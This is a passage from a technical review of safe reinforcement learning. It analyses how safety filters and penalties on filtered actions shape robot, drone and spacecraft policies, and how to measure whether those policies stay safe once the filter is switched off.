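Suppose the reward includes a penalty that is zero for safe proposals and positive for unsafe ones, such as the squared reward penalty w‖u − v‖². Any policy has a filtered version that directly proposes whatever the filter would have executed. The filter leaves these proposals unchanged, so the robot moves exactly as before and earns the same task return, with no penalty.

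Let J be a policy's expected task return with the filter on, and C its expected discounted sum of penalties. Then

penalised return of the filtered version = J ≥ J − C = penalised return of the original.

The best penalised return therefore equals the best return without a penalty. An optimal policy under the penalty must also have C = 0, because otherwise its filtered version would do better. So, with probability one, it proposes no unsafe actions in the states it visits.

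In theory, this holds for any positive weight w and for both constant and squared penalties. The filter doesn't have to be perfect, but it must leave its own outputs unchanged. If it is also perfect, the theorem applies, and the optimal policy matches the best safe policy.

The argument covers only the states the policy visits, which matters if someone later removes the filter. An optimal penalised policy would behave exactly as before if the starting states and dynamics stayed the same. But if a gust of wind pushed the robot into a state it had never visited, the argument would not rule out an unsafe proposal there.

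Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues give an informal version of this argument. They reason that an optimal policy would never propose an action that the filter both corrects and penalises. They add that in practice the penalty's weight affects what the policy learns, and that training may still produce a policy that proposes unsafe actions.

The filter is essential here. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) studied failure penalties without a filter in *Safe Value Functions* and found that the penalty has to exceed a threshold. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 0, while an unsafe action gives a reward of 1 and leads to failure one step later. With γ = 0.1 and a failure penalty p, the unsafe action is worth 1 − 0.1p, which is more than the safe action is worth until p reaches 10.

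The penalty threshold rises steeply if failure comes long after the mistake that made it unavoidable. Massiani and colleagues' formula for a sufficient penalty includes a factor of 1/γᵀ, where γ is the discount factor and T is the longest possible delay in time steps. For a delay of 100 steps, this factor is about 2.7 with γ = 0.99 but about 38,000 with γ = 0.9. With a filter there is no such threshold. An unsafe proposal moves the robot exactly as its safe replacement would, so even a tiny penalty makes the unsafe proposal the worse choice.

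### Whether the penalty changes the goal

Markgraf and colleagues write that adding a penalty changes the optimisation goal. This is compatible with the result above, because the penalty changes the scores of many policies but not the best score. Suppose that at p = 0.8, where the filter from the running example allows at most 1.0 m/s, the reward equals the executed speed and w is 1:

| Proposed (m/s) | Executed (m/s) | Reward | Reward minus penalty |
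|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.19 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Proposals of 1.9 and 1.0 tie for first place without the penalty. Adding the penalty moves 1.9 to last place, while 1.0 keeps its full reward. The penalty changes how policies rank, and therefore the path training takes, but the best reward is still 1.0.

Markgraf and colleagues also argue that the per-sample loss leads to a different optimal value function from the reward penalty, but this seems too strong. Both penalties are zero for safe proposals, so the same replacement argument applies to both, and neither changes the best achievable return. The two penalties differ in how they score policies that are not yet optimal.

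The argument applies to an actor penalty only if the actor's loss evaluates the critic at the executed action, as the per-sample loss does. Kushwaha and Biron's method instead evaluates the critic at the action the actor proposes, before filtering. An unsafe proposal can therefore score better than its filtered version, as in the earlier example where the actor settled at 1.5 m/s.

### A margin that costs speed

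The argument also depends on the actor being able to represent its filtered version. A deterministic actor can do this by proposing exactly 1.0 m/s. But many actors draw their proposals from a normal distribution, and filtering moves all the unsafe draws onto the boundary, as Gros and colleagues illustrate. If the mean is 1.0 m/s and the standard deviation is 0.3 m/s, the filtered proposal is exactly 1.0 m/s half the time and slower otherwise, which no normal distribution can reproduce.

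The actor can then reduce its penalty only by lowering its mean or its standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation stays at 0.3. With the mean at 1.0, half the proposals are unsafe, and the expected squared excess over the limit is 0.3²/2 = 0.045. With the mean at 0.7, one standard deviation below the limit, only 15.9% of proposals are unsafe and the expected squared excess is about 0.007, but the average executed speed falls from 0.88 to 0.68 m/s.

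How far the mean moves depends on the weight. If the reward at this step is the executed speed and later steps don't matter, the best mean satisfies

probability of a safe draw = 2w × expected excess over the limit.

The left side is the speed gained by raising the mean slightly, and the right side is the added penalty. Solving the equation for different weights gives:

| Weight w | Best mean (m/s) | Unsafe proposals | Expected squared excess | Average executed speed (m/s) |
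|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 64% | 0.077 | 0.93 |
| 2.1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.045 | 0.88 |
| 17 | 0.70 | 16% | 0.007 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 4% | 0.001 | 0.47 |

A normal distribution always has some chance of exceeding the limit, so here a larger weight increases the margin and reduces speed further. The margin can also remain when it is no longer needed. An actor trained with w = 17 has a mean of 0.7, so if engineers switch off the randomness at deployment, the robot drives at 0.7 m/s even though it could safely drive at 1.0.

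The performance loss shrinks if the actor becomes less random during training. With the mean at 1.0 and the standard deviation down to 0.03, the average executed speed is 0.988 and the expected squared excess is 0.00045. The filter still changes half the proposals, but only slightly.

A designer can also penalise only the mean action, as Markgraf and colleagues do when they apply the per-sample loss to a stochastic policy. They compare the mean with its projection and ignore the random draws. In the example above, a weight of 17 would then leave the mean at about 1.01 instead of 0.70. The robot would lose almost no speed when it runs on the mean action, but about half of its random proposals would still be unsafe.

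### Entropy bonuses

The replacement argument does not hold for SAC, because SAC also rewards entropy, a measure of how spread out the actor's proposals are. The filtered version of a policy earns the same task return and incurs no penalty, but it loses entropy wherever the filter maps many proposals to the same action.

A filter can even let an actor propose random speeds without losing reward. Suppose two actors are trained at p = 0.8, with the executed speed as the reward and an entropy weight α of 0.1. The first spreads its proposals evenly between 1.0 and 2.0 m/s, so the robot always moves at 1.0 m/s. The second proposes speeds close to 0.97 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and almost never exceeds the limit. The first actor gets 0.03 more from speed and 0.32 more from the entropy bonus. Its expected penalty is w/3, so its total is still higher unless w is above about 1.05.

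This adds to a more general problem with entropy bonuses. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) finds that rewarding entropy helps exploration and robustness but can cause failure in control tasks that need precise, low-entropy policies. Driving exactly at a safety limit requires such precision. Lowering α late in training would reduce the conflict, but the actor would then explore less.

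### Filters that are too strict or too soft

If a filter is stricter than necessary, the results above hold only relative to that filter's limits. Suppose the robot is 20 cm from the wall and has to come within 1 cm of it. The filter with η = 0.5 lets it halve the distance at each step, so it needs five steps, while a perfect filter would let it get there in one. The penalty doesn't add to this delay, but it trains the actor to keep within the overly strict limit. If engineers later switched to a perfect filter, an actor that still proposed 1.9 m/s would reach the target in one step, while a penalised actor that had learned to propose 1.0 m/s would stay slow until it was retrained. The overly strict limit on HalfCheetah may have had this kind of effect.

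Filters with slack cause a different problem, because they may change their own outputs when given them as proposals. For the robot at the wall, this second change is negligible, because the filter makes almost the full correction the first time. But on the quadrotor task, the filter seems to have made only about 9% of each correction, so a proposal that copied its output would still have about 91% of the original excess, and the filter would change it again. Replacing the original proposal with the filter's output then alters the quadrotor's motion and removes only a small part of the penalty, so the argument no longer applies.

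### Weights that are too small or too large

In theory every positive weight leads to the same best return, but the weight still affects what the actor learns. If it is very small, the critic's errors can hide the difference between a safe proposal and an unsafe one. If it is very large, penalties can dominate the rewards early in training, when unsafe proposals are common. Massiani and colleagues similarly warn that failure penalties much larger than necessary can hurt exploration or make the problem numerically difficult.

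Markgraf and colleagues' pendulum results with TD3 suggest that a penalty can lower the return without a real conflict between safety and the task. With the filter in the environment, the mean returns and interventions per episode were:

| Penalty weight | Return | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| None | −11.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | −13.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | −29.3 | 0 |
| 1 | −23.3 | 0.07 |
| 2 | −45.5 | 0 |

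The actor trained without a penalty rarely needed the filter. It would therefore have incurred almost no penalty at any of these weights and would have scored better than the actors trained with them. The larger weights seem to have produced worse policies, although the returns varied widely, with standard deviations of about 20 at the three largest weights. The noise that TD3 adds to actions during training may have contributed, because penalizing noisy proposals favours keeping a margin here too.

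Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues saw a milder version of this on a simulated drone, where the filtered return peaked at a weight of 1 and was about 5% lower at 100.

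## What needing the filter less means, and how to measure it

A policy can need its filter less in three senses, which we can call low intervention, unaided safety and unaided robustness. Low intervention means the filter rarely intervenes while it is on. Unaided safety means the policy stays safe with the filter off and nothing else changed. Unaided robustness means the policy stays safe without the filter even under disturbances or in new surroundings.

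An actor can have one of these properties without the next. Suppose the robot's actor proposes safe velocities near the wall on all but one step in 5,000, and on that step it proposes 2.0 m/s at p = 0.9. The filter almost never intervenes, but without it that one step takes the robot 10 cm past the wall. Now suppose the actor always proposes exactly the filter's limit. The robot is safe without the filter on level ground, but on the slope from the earlier example it hits the wall, as the filtered robot did.

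Which property matters depends on whether the policy will be deployed with a filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the training filter on at deployment and trains its policies to avoid unnecessary overrides, so it needs only low intervention. Yang and colleagues' humanoid climbs outdoor stairs of varying height and roughness without a filter, which requires unaided robustness.

### The measures

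In the table below, u is the proposed action, v the executed action and ξ the slack.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Intervention rate | Share of steps at which ‖v − u‖ exceeds a small threshold |
| Episodes with an intervention | Share of episodes with at least one such step |
| Correction size | ‖v − u‖, averaged over all steps or over corrected steps only |
| Slack rate | Share of steps at which ξ is above zero |
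| Violation rate | Share of steps, or of episodes, that break the task's own limit |
| Return with and without the filter | Task reward per episode under each condition |

The intervention rate depends on the filter as well as the policy. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained agents to dock a simulated spacecraft under a speed limit that tightens as the craft approaches. They trained some of the agents with PPO and a penalty for speeding, but without a filter. In tests, a filter that handed control to a backup controller only at the last moment intervened about once per episode on these agents. A filter based on barrier constraints intervened about 135 times per episode on agents trained the same way. When tested without a filter, both groups broke the speed limit on only about one step per episode.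 A high intervention rate can therefore come from a cautious filter, even when the policy is nearly safe by itself.

Correction size separates small excesses from large ones, but an average can hide a few dangerous steps. Gadipudi and colleagues ran policies without a filter and recorded how far each action fell short of the filter's constraint. One policy, trained with a filter and a reward penalty, had a root-mean-square shortfall of 0.04 m/s and collided in 22% of episodes. Another, trained with their own method, had a slightly larger shortfall of 0.05 m/s but collided in only 0.7%. The two policies controlled teams of different sizes, and the first result comes from a single seed, so these figures don't fairly compare the methods. But a policy with a small average shortfall can still collide, so the largest corrections are worth reporting too.

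The slack rate also needs to be reported with the size of the slack. The filter in KCBF-SAC uses a little slack whenever it intervenes, so if we count every ξ above zero, the slack rate is at least as high as the intervention rate, even when all the slack is harmless.

### What tests with the filter on can prove

Suppose a policy runs twice from the same state with the same random draws, once with the filter and once without. Both runs execute the same actions and reach the same states until the filter first changes a proposed action. Gadipudi and colleagues prove this for robots that set their velocity directly, but the argument works for any dynamics if the random disturbances are also the same in both runs.

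If the filtered run has no intervention at all, the unfiltered run is the same run, and a valid filter guarantees that it contains no failure. The policy can therefore fail unaided only in episodes in which the filter would have intervened at least once. Per episode, this means

chance of unaided failure ≤ chance of at least one intervention.

Both sides must use the same starting states, dynamics and episode length. The actor must also choose its actions in the same way, so results from a test that uses the mean action don't apply to a deployment that samples actions randomly. Every correction counts as an intervention, however small. The filter must be valid, with a correct model and no slack. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) points out that a filter keeps acting outside the conditions it was designed for, but without any guarantee. If the filter sometimes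 fails, we have to add its failure rate to the right-hand side.

This bound is useful because engineers can collect the evidence with the filter on, before risking a real robot without it. If 300 episodes pass without an intervention, the chance of an intervention per episode is below about 1% with 95% confidence, and so is the chance of unaided failure. The 300 episodes must all come from the same trained policy, because training with another random seed produces a different policy.

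Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, build the same idea into training. Their method, SAILR, has a backup policy that takes over when a proposed action looks riskier than the backup's own by more than a set amount. For the learner, the episode then ends with a reward of −1. They prove that if a policy's return in this shortened task is within ε of the best possible, removing the filter raises the policy's chance of failure by at most ε. (They average the chance of failure over episode lengths, weighted by the discount factor.) This requirement is strict because, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step and γ = 0.99, returns can reach 100, so limiting the added risk to 5% means the policy's return must be within 0.05 of the best.

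### From steps to episodes

Many studies report only the intervention rate per step. This still gives a bound, because the chance of at least one intervention can't exceed the expected number of interventions, which is the rate times the number of steps. For a rate of 0.02%, like the one Kushwaha and Biron report for the cart-tracking task, the bound depends heavily on the length of an episode:

| Steps per episode | Expected interventions | Bound on unaided failure | Chance of an intervention if steps were independent |
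|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.05 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 20% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 100% | 63% |

The bound is uninformative from 5,000 steps on, so a per-step rate that sounds negligible can still allow a high probability of failure over a long run.

Counting the episodes that contain an intervention gives more information than the per-step rate, because interventions tend to cluster. A hundred episodes of 250 steps contain 25,000 steps, so a rate of 0.02% means five interventions. If they fell in five different episodes, the estimated chance of an intervention is 5% per episode. If they all fell in one episode, it is 1%, though the per-step rate is the same. These estimates are rough with so few episodes, and their 95% upper limits are about 10% and 5%.

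The true chance of failure can be far below the bound. Hamilton and colleagues trained SAC agents to balance a pendulum behind a filter, without any penalty, and tested them with the filter on in 1,000 episodes of 200 steps. The filter intervened 37 times in total, so the bound is 3.7%. In 1,000 episodes without the filter, the average length was 199.807 steps, with a standard deviation of 6.1. Since a failure ends the episode, these figures match one episode failing after 7 steps and the rest running to the end, which would be a failure rate of 0.1%.

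### After the first unsafe action

The bound treats every episode with an intervention as a possible failure because the runs with and without the filter diverge at that point. Suppose the actor proposes 1.8 m/s at p = 0.8. With the filter on, the robot moves to 0.9. Without it, the robot moves to 0.98, only 2 cm from the wall. From there, it avoids a collision if the actor proposes to stop, but hits the wall if the actor proposes 0.3 m/s. The filter-on data include the actor's next proposal at 0.9 but not at 0.98, so we can't tell from them whether the robot would have hit the wall without the filter.

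For the same reason, tests with the filter on can't prove that a policy is unsafe. If the filter is much more cautious than the task requires, a policy that it corrects at every step might still never crash without it.

To say more, one has to know what the policy does in states that the filter normally prevents. Gadipudi and colleagues compute the shortfall of the policy's actions in artificial near-collision states. They then assume that the unfiltered robots visit no region of states more than C times as often as their artificial sample does. For robots that set their velocity directly, the chance of hitting a given obstacle at a given step is then at most

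C × (mean squared shortfall) / (α × margin)²

where α is the rate in the continuous-time barrier condition and the margin is the extra distance that the filter keeps from the obstacle.

The formula covers the whole unfiltered run, including everything after the first unsafe action, but it can be very loose. For one policy controlling five robots, the root-mean-square shortfall was 0.05 m/s. With α = 3 per second, a margin of 7.5 cm and a measured C of at most 0.83, the bound is about 4% per step, and its sum over 25 steps exceeds 100%. In tests of up to 1,000 steps, 0.7% of episodes had a collision. The shortfall is still useful for comparing policies, because among the 21 policies of this kind that Gadipudi and colleagues checked, those with larger shortfalls generally collided more often.

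### Results that look safe

A policy that stands still does well on every safety measure. If the robot on the line always proposes zero, the filter never intervenes, and the robot never hits the wall with or without the filter. Only the return shows that it has learned nothing useful. Kushwaha and Biron found a milder form of this early in training on Walker. After 150,000 steps, all the settings they tried looked safe because the robot had not yet learned to move fast, and the differences appeared later. Violation rates are therefore easiest to interpret when policies have similar returns.

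A filter can also not intervene because its constraint is too loose. If every available action satisfies the constraint, the intervention rate and the slack rate are both zero, whatever the policy does. This may have happened on CartPole. One way to check is to run a known unsafe policy with the filter on. If the filter still doesn't intervene, a low intervention rate for the trained policy is little evidence that the policy is safe.

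The slack rate helps distinguish a loose constraint from an impossible one. A satisfied constraint needs no slack, so the constraint was often not trivially satisfied in Walker and HalfCheetah, where Kushwaha and Biron report high slack rates.

Hamilton and colleagues' docking results have a different problem. In three dimensions, PPO agents trained with a filter and a penalty triggered no interventions in 1,000 filtered episodes. The bound implies that they should almost never break the speed limit without the filter, but in 1,000 unfiltered episodes they broke it on about one step per episode. They were probably also speeding with the filter on. The study counts interventions in filtered tests and violations in unfiltered ones, so speeding that the filter allowed would not appear in either count. The returns fit this explanation, because each speeding step lowers the return by at least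 0.1. Filtered runs without any speeding should therefore have scored about 0.1 higher than unfiltered runs, but both averaged 2.09. The filter probably allowed speeds that count as violations. Counting violations by the task's own limit, with the filter on as well as off, is safer.

### Two misleading runs on Walker

Kushwaha and Biron's ablation on Walker shows how far the measures can disagree. Their main runs, with η = 0.9, had a return of 2,607 and violations on 37.0% of steps. They then trained one seed each with η = 0.7 and η = 0.5, which let the robot approach its speed limit less quickly:

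| η | Interventions | Violations | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 85% | 6.7% | about 26 |
| 0.5 | 6.2% | 84.5% | 3,405 |

The η = 0.7 setting had the lowest violation rate of the three because the robot hardly moved. Its return was about 1% of that of the main runs. Kushwaha and Biron explain that the filter overrode the actor so often that the actor never learned to walk properly. Some episodes were short and cautious, and others ended in severe failures.

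With η = 0.5, the policy broke the limit even more often than plain SAC, although its low intervention rate and high return could suggest that it had learned to stay within the limit.

Kushwaha and Biron attribute the low intervention rate to a constraint that the motors usually could not satisfy, so that slack absorbed the shortfall. This explanation seems incomplete. When no action satisfies the constraint, a filter with a heavy slack penalty should still push the action as far toward safety as the motors allow, which would count as an intervention unless the actor had already proposed that action. For a robot moving steadily above the speed limit, h is negative and the constraint falls short by ρ + η|h|, which is positive for every η. So the filter should have corrected the actor on most of the steps with violations. Perhaps most corrections were too small to pass the threshold, or the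 count left out steps with slack. The correction sizes for that run would show which explanation is right. With only one seed per setting, some of the difference between the two runs may also be chance.

### Designing the test

To find out whether a penalty makes a policy safe by itself, one has to separate its effect from the filter's effect on training. This takes four kinds of training, with each resulting policy tested with the filter on and off:

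| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | Can the filter control an unsafe policy? | How dangerous is the task? |
| Penalty only | How often does the filter still intervene? | Is the penalty enough by itself? |
| Filter only | How well does the pair perform? | Does the policy depend on the filter? |
| Filter and penalty | Do interventions become rare? | Is the policy safe unaided? |

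In penalty-only training, the robot executes the proposed action, but the software still computes what the filter would do and penalises the difference between the two. The penalty's effect on unaided safety is the difference between the last two rows with the filter off. Comparing the second and fourth rows shows whether training behind the filter adds anything to the penalty. Running the same policy with and without its filter measures how much it depends on the filter.

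Yang and colleagues trained all four combinations for their navigation task and repeated the experiment with random disturbances to the robot's motion. They tested each setting in 1,000 random environments. But they never turned the filter on when testing the policies trained without it, so two of the eight cells in the table are empty. They also report only success rates, so it is unclear how many failed runs ended in a collision and how many ran out of time.

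Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, with ten random seeds per setting, and tested each finished agent with the filter on and with it off, for 100 episodes per condition. They call an agent dependent if it can't be safe and successful without the filter, and the sign they look for is a large drop in return and success when the filter is off.

The change in return when the filter is removed can be misleading, because Hamilton and colleagues' test return includes penalties for speeding. For one group of docking agents, removing the filter raised the return from −33 to −24 but lowered the success rate from 50% to 44%. The unfiltered episodes were much shorter, so the agents had less time to collect penalties. Violations should therefore be reported separately from the return, which should contain only the task reward. If a crash ends the episode, the share of episodes with a crash is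 more informative than the share of steps with one.

The comparison also has to be fair to the policies trained without a filter. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier studies, they found three recurring problems:

- only the filtered learners started from easier states;
- unfiltered learners had to go on after a crash and learn to recover from situations that no real machine could recover from;
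- researchers tuned the settings of the safe method but left the ordinary one at its defaults.

After they corrected for these differences, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared. They recommend at least five seeds, since an agent may come to depend on its filter with some seeds but not others.

The filter's constraint can still be computed when the filter is off. Gadipudi and colleagues did this during 100 unfiltered episodes for each of 75 policies, so they could see where each policy first broke the constraint and what happened next. For robots that set their velocity directly, all 724 collisions came after shortfalls in meeting the constraint had added up to more than the safety margin, as their theory requires. A record like this distinguishes policies that recover after an unsafe action from policies that never take one.

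Testing unaided robustness means repeating the filter-off tests under conditions that differ from training, such as pushes, altered dynamics, unfamiliar layouts or starting states close to the boundary. Gadipudi and colleagues took policies trained with three robots and tested them unchanged in teams of up to twenty. Each changed condition also needs a run with the filter on, because the filter may fail there too, or the task may have become harder. In their most crowded training scenes, the filter itself got only 95% of the robots to their goals, so an unfiltered policy that reached 93% was only two percentage points worse.

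## What happened when the filter was switched off

The most complete comparison comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained all four combinations of filter and penalty on a navigation task to test CBF-RL, their method of using both. A simulated robot sets its own velocity and has to reach a goal in a walled arena without hitting a wall or an obstacle. The start, the goal and the obstacles are in new random places each time. The researchers trained each policy with PPO and counted how often it reached the goal in 1,000 arenas:

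| Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

### What the filter and the penalty each contributed

The penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement in success with the filter off. It raised success by 40.5 percentage points when the robot trained without a filter, and by 54.0 points when it trained with one. Training with the filter but without the penalty left success 12.7 points lower than ordinary training did. The filter prevents collisions, so the policy never loses reward for them and doesn't learn that its unsafe proposals would cause them, as it could in ordinary training.

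When training already included the penalty, adding the filter raised the unaided success rate by only 0.8 points. At these success rates, the standard error of the difference between two samples of 1,000 arenas is about 1.2 points, and a different training seed could change the result further. These runs therefore give no good evidence that training with the filter improves the policy's success once the filter is switched off, although the filter did prevent collisions during training.

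The filter's contribution to training looks larger in a second set of runs, where random noise with a standard deviation of 20% of the maximum speed disturbed the robot's velocity. Without a run-time filter, the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded in 91.7% of arenas, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with only the penalty. The 4.1-point gap is about three standard errors, so training with a filter may make the policy more robust when it runs without one.

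Switching off the filter lowered even the best policy's success rate from 99.0% to 92.7%, which means 73 failures in 1,000 arenas instead of 10. Some of these failures may have been timeouts instead of collisions, so the drop doesn't measure safety alone.

### The penalty in CBF-RL

The penalty in CBF-RL is a reward penalty with two parts. With the filter's constraint in the form a·u ≥ b, the robot's reward changes by

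min(a·u − b, 0) + exp(−‖u − v‖² / σ²) − 1

where u is the proposed action, v is the executed action and σ is a constant. Both parts are zero for a safe proposal. For an unsafe one, the first part subtracts the shortfall, and the second subtracts an amount that grows with the correction but never exceeds 1.

Yang and colleagues set σ to 0.5 in the navigation task and multiplied the whole expression by 100. For the robot 0.2 m from the wall, with a limit of 1.0 m/s, the penalty works out as follows:

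| Proposed (m/s) | Shortfall part | Correction part | Total after multiplying by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | −0.10 | −0.04 | −14 |
| 1.9 | −0.90 | −0.96 | −186 |

The correction part has almost levelled off by 1.9 m/s, but the shortfall part keeps growing at a constant rate, so the penalty still gives a clear signal to slow down when a proposal is very unsafe. Because the barrier function measures distance, ‖a‖ equals 1, and the penalty avoids the scaling problem that made Kushwaha and Biron's actor penalty so weak on the quadrotor.

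This penalty is very large compared with the task's other rewards. The policy receives 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision, −10 for running out of time, and 20 per step for moving toward the goal at full speed. The penalty for proposing 0.1 m/s too much is therefore 14 times the penalty for a collision. The policy trained with neither filter nor penalty had little incentive to avoid obstacles beyond any later reward it lost by crashing. A heavier collision penalty might have raised its 51.4%, so the comparison probably overstates the advantage of penalising unsafe proposals over penalising crashes.

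### A second test of CBF-RL

Gadipudi and colleagues tested CBF-RL again in November 2026, alongside their own method, in which the actor imitates the filter in artificial near-collision states. They recorded collisions and goals reached separately. Each figure below comes from three training seeds, with 100 unfiltered episodes per seed. The robots could sense only what was nearby. In half of the settings, they controlled their acceleration instead of their velocity, so they could not stop instantly.

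| Robots / obstacles | Robot controls | CBF-RL: episodes with a collision | CBF-RL: robots reaching goal | Imitation: episodes with a collision | Imitation: robots reaching goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 4 | velocity | 0% | 99.3% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 / 4 | acceleration | 2.7% | 99.0% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 / 2 | velocity | 5.7% | 37.7% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 / 2 | acceleration | 22.7% | 99.3% | 0% | 100% |
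| 3 / 4 | velocity | 4.7% | 0% | 0% | 95.4% |
| 3 / 4 | acceleration | 44.0% | 11.4% | 0% | 93.4% |

For a single robot that sets its velocity, CBF-RL did even better than in the original study. It did worse when the robot had to brake in advance, and much worse with three robots. In the fifth row, its policy collided in 4.7% of episodes, but no robot reached its goal, so the low collision rate is weak evidence of skill. CBF-RL was designed for single robots, and researchers proposing a rival method ran this comparison, so the results for teams may understate what a well-adapted version could do.

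The imitation method had no collisions in these 1,800 episodes. Versions of it that observed the whole scene did collide. With three robots and four obstacles, they collided in 7.3% of episodes when controlling velocity and 8.3% when controlling acceleration.

### Humanoid robots without a filter

Yang and colleagues also trained policies in simulation for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot, then ran them on the real robot without a run-time filter. In one task, an operator commanded the robot to walk into obstacles. A depth camera located the obstacles, and the robot changed its velocity to go around them.

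The other task was climbing stairs. The barrier function was the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, so the penalty discouraged the robot from kicking the stair. The robot had no camera image of the stairs and had to estimate their height from its joints and motion. It climbed stairs with 14 cm and 30 cm risers. On the 30 cm risers, a policy trained without the CBF terms caught its feet and stumbled.

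These demonstrations show that a policy can transfer to real hardware and work without a filter, at least for a while. They include no failure rates and no humanoid trained with only the filter or only the penalty. For the stairs, the researchers also changed the reward for lifting the feet and added a penalty on the force of the swinging foot, which could explain part of the improvement.

### How heavy the penalty has to be

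In theory, with any positive penalty, an optimal policy proposes only safe actions in the states it visits with the filter on. To see what happens in practice, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained quadrotor policies with different penalty weights and then removed the filter.

Their simulated drone had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. It earned up to 1 per step for staying close to the moving reference point, which gives a maximum return of 250. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure-eight, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would break the position limit. They trained PPO policies with five seeds per setting and tested each from 100 safe starting states. The policies trained without a filter received a penalty for each step that broke a constraint, while the others received a penalty proportional to the squared correction:

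| Training | Penalty weight | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter | 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| No filter | 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 |
| With filter | 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| With filter | 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| With filter | 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| With filter | 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a weight of 0.1, the policy was nearly useless without its filter. Its return was 11.2, which a drone would earn by tracking the path perfectly for 0.2 seconds and then flying away. At a weight of 10, removing the filter no longer changed the average return, but the standard deviation rose from 14 to 50, so some flights probably still went badly. At a weight of 100, the standard deviation without the filter was 19.

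A penalty weight of 1 gave the highest return in tests with the filter on, but the resulting policy lost 85% of its return without the filter. A designer who tunes the penalty with the filter on could therefore unknowingly choose a policy that depends on it.

The units of the penalty may explain why small weights had so little effect. The drone's actions are the thrusts of its four rotors. The simulated drone, a Crazyflie 2.0, weighs about 27 grams, so each rotor needs about 0.07 newtons of thrust to hover. If the penalty uses newtons, a correction as large as the entire hovering thrust lowers the reward by only about 0.002 per step at a weight of 0.1 and 0.02 at a weight of 1, compared with a tracking reward of up to 1. At a weight of 10, it lowers the reward by about 0.2, which is large enough to matter.

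Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that every policy broke the constraints without its filter, although larger penalties of either kind led to fewer violations. No policy broke them with the filter on. They counted violations separately from return. The policies trained without a filter earned more when nothing stopped them from leaving the permitted area, since the path itself goes outside it, so a high return without the filter doesn't mean that a policy was safe.

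The filter's main safety benefit came during training. Policies trained with it from safe starting states broke constraints on about 0.2% of steps, compared with 67% to 83% for policies without it. The remaining violations came from slack in the filter. The filter made each training step about five times slower, but policies trained with it needed far fewer steps to learn.

The same group then trained policies for a real Crazyflie in a more detailed simulator, with random variation in the drone's dynamics. The real drone flew a flat figure-eight twice in 15 seconds, five times per policy, for a maximum return of 375:

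| Training | Penalty weight | Violations in training | Return on the real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 47.7% | 263.5 |
| No filter | 1 | 14.3% | 311.7 |
| With filter | 0.1 | 11.9% | 314.2 |
| With filter | 1 | 6.3% | 316.1 |
| With filter | 10 | 2.7% | 305.5 |

These returns are for flights with the filter on, so they don't show whether the drone could have flown safely without it. But the filter used a simplified model and let some unsafe actions through, so the violation rate during training partly depended on what the policy proposed. That rate fell from 11.9% to 2.7% with heavier penalties, which suggests that they made the proposed actions safer.

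### Spacecraft that depended on their filter

Hamilton and colleagues had already found in 2022 that agents sometimes come to depend on a filter, and that whether they do varies with the random seed. Their clearest cases come from the docking task, in which a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and must arrive at less than 0.2 m/s. The table shows PPO agents in the two-dimensional version, with ten seeds per row. Two of the filters switch to a backup controller when the spacecraft is about to leave the safe set, and the third makes the smallest change that satisfies a set of barrier constraints. The safe set can come from a formula or from simulating where the backup controller would take the spacecraft.

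| Filter in training | Penalty | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Speeding steps per episode, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup controller, formula | No | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Backup controller, formula | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Backup controller, simulation | No | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Backup controller, simulation | Yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Barrier constraints, formula | No | 96% | 23% | 127 |
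| Barrier constraints, formula | Yes | 93% | 80% | 153 |

All three groups trained without the penalty broke the speed limit on well over a hundred steps per episode once the filter was off. The penalty stopped this for one filter but not for the other two.

The size of the penalty may explain this. Each intervention reduced the agent's reward by 0.001, while each speeding step reduced it by at least 0.1, and both penalties seem to have applied in the penalised runs. If a filter stopped all speeding, only the intervention penalty would remain. In the fourth row, the agents triggered 108 interventions per episode, which took about 0.1 off a return of roughly 2. Agents whose filter let some speeding through would receive the much larger speeding penalty and could learn from that instead.

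The returns support this explanation. They include a penalty for speeding, so they show whether agents were speeding with the filter on. In two dimensions, agents trained with the simulation-based backup filter but no penalty on interventions averaged 2.0, which is too high for them to have sped much, and the agents trained with the intervention penalty stayed dependent on the filter. In three dimensions, the same type of filter allowed a lot of speeding, and agents trained without the intervention penalty averaged −33. Those trained with it docked 92% of the time without the filter and sped on only about one step per episode. The good results of training with a filter and an intervention penalty may therefore be due more to the filter's failure to block all speeding than to the penalty.

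This account explains the barrier filter's results less well. That filter also let speeding through, but its penalised agents learned to avoid speeding only while it was on.

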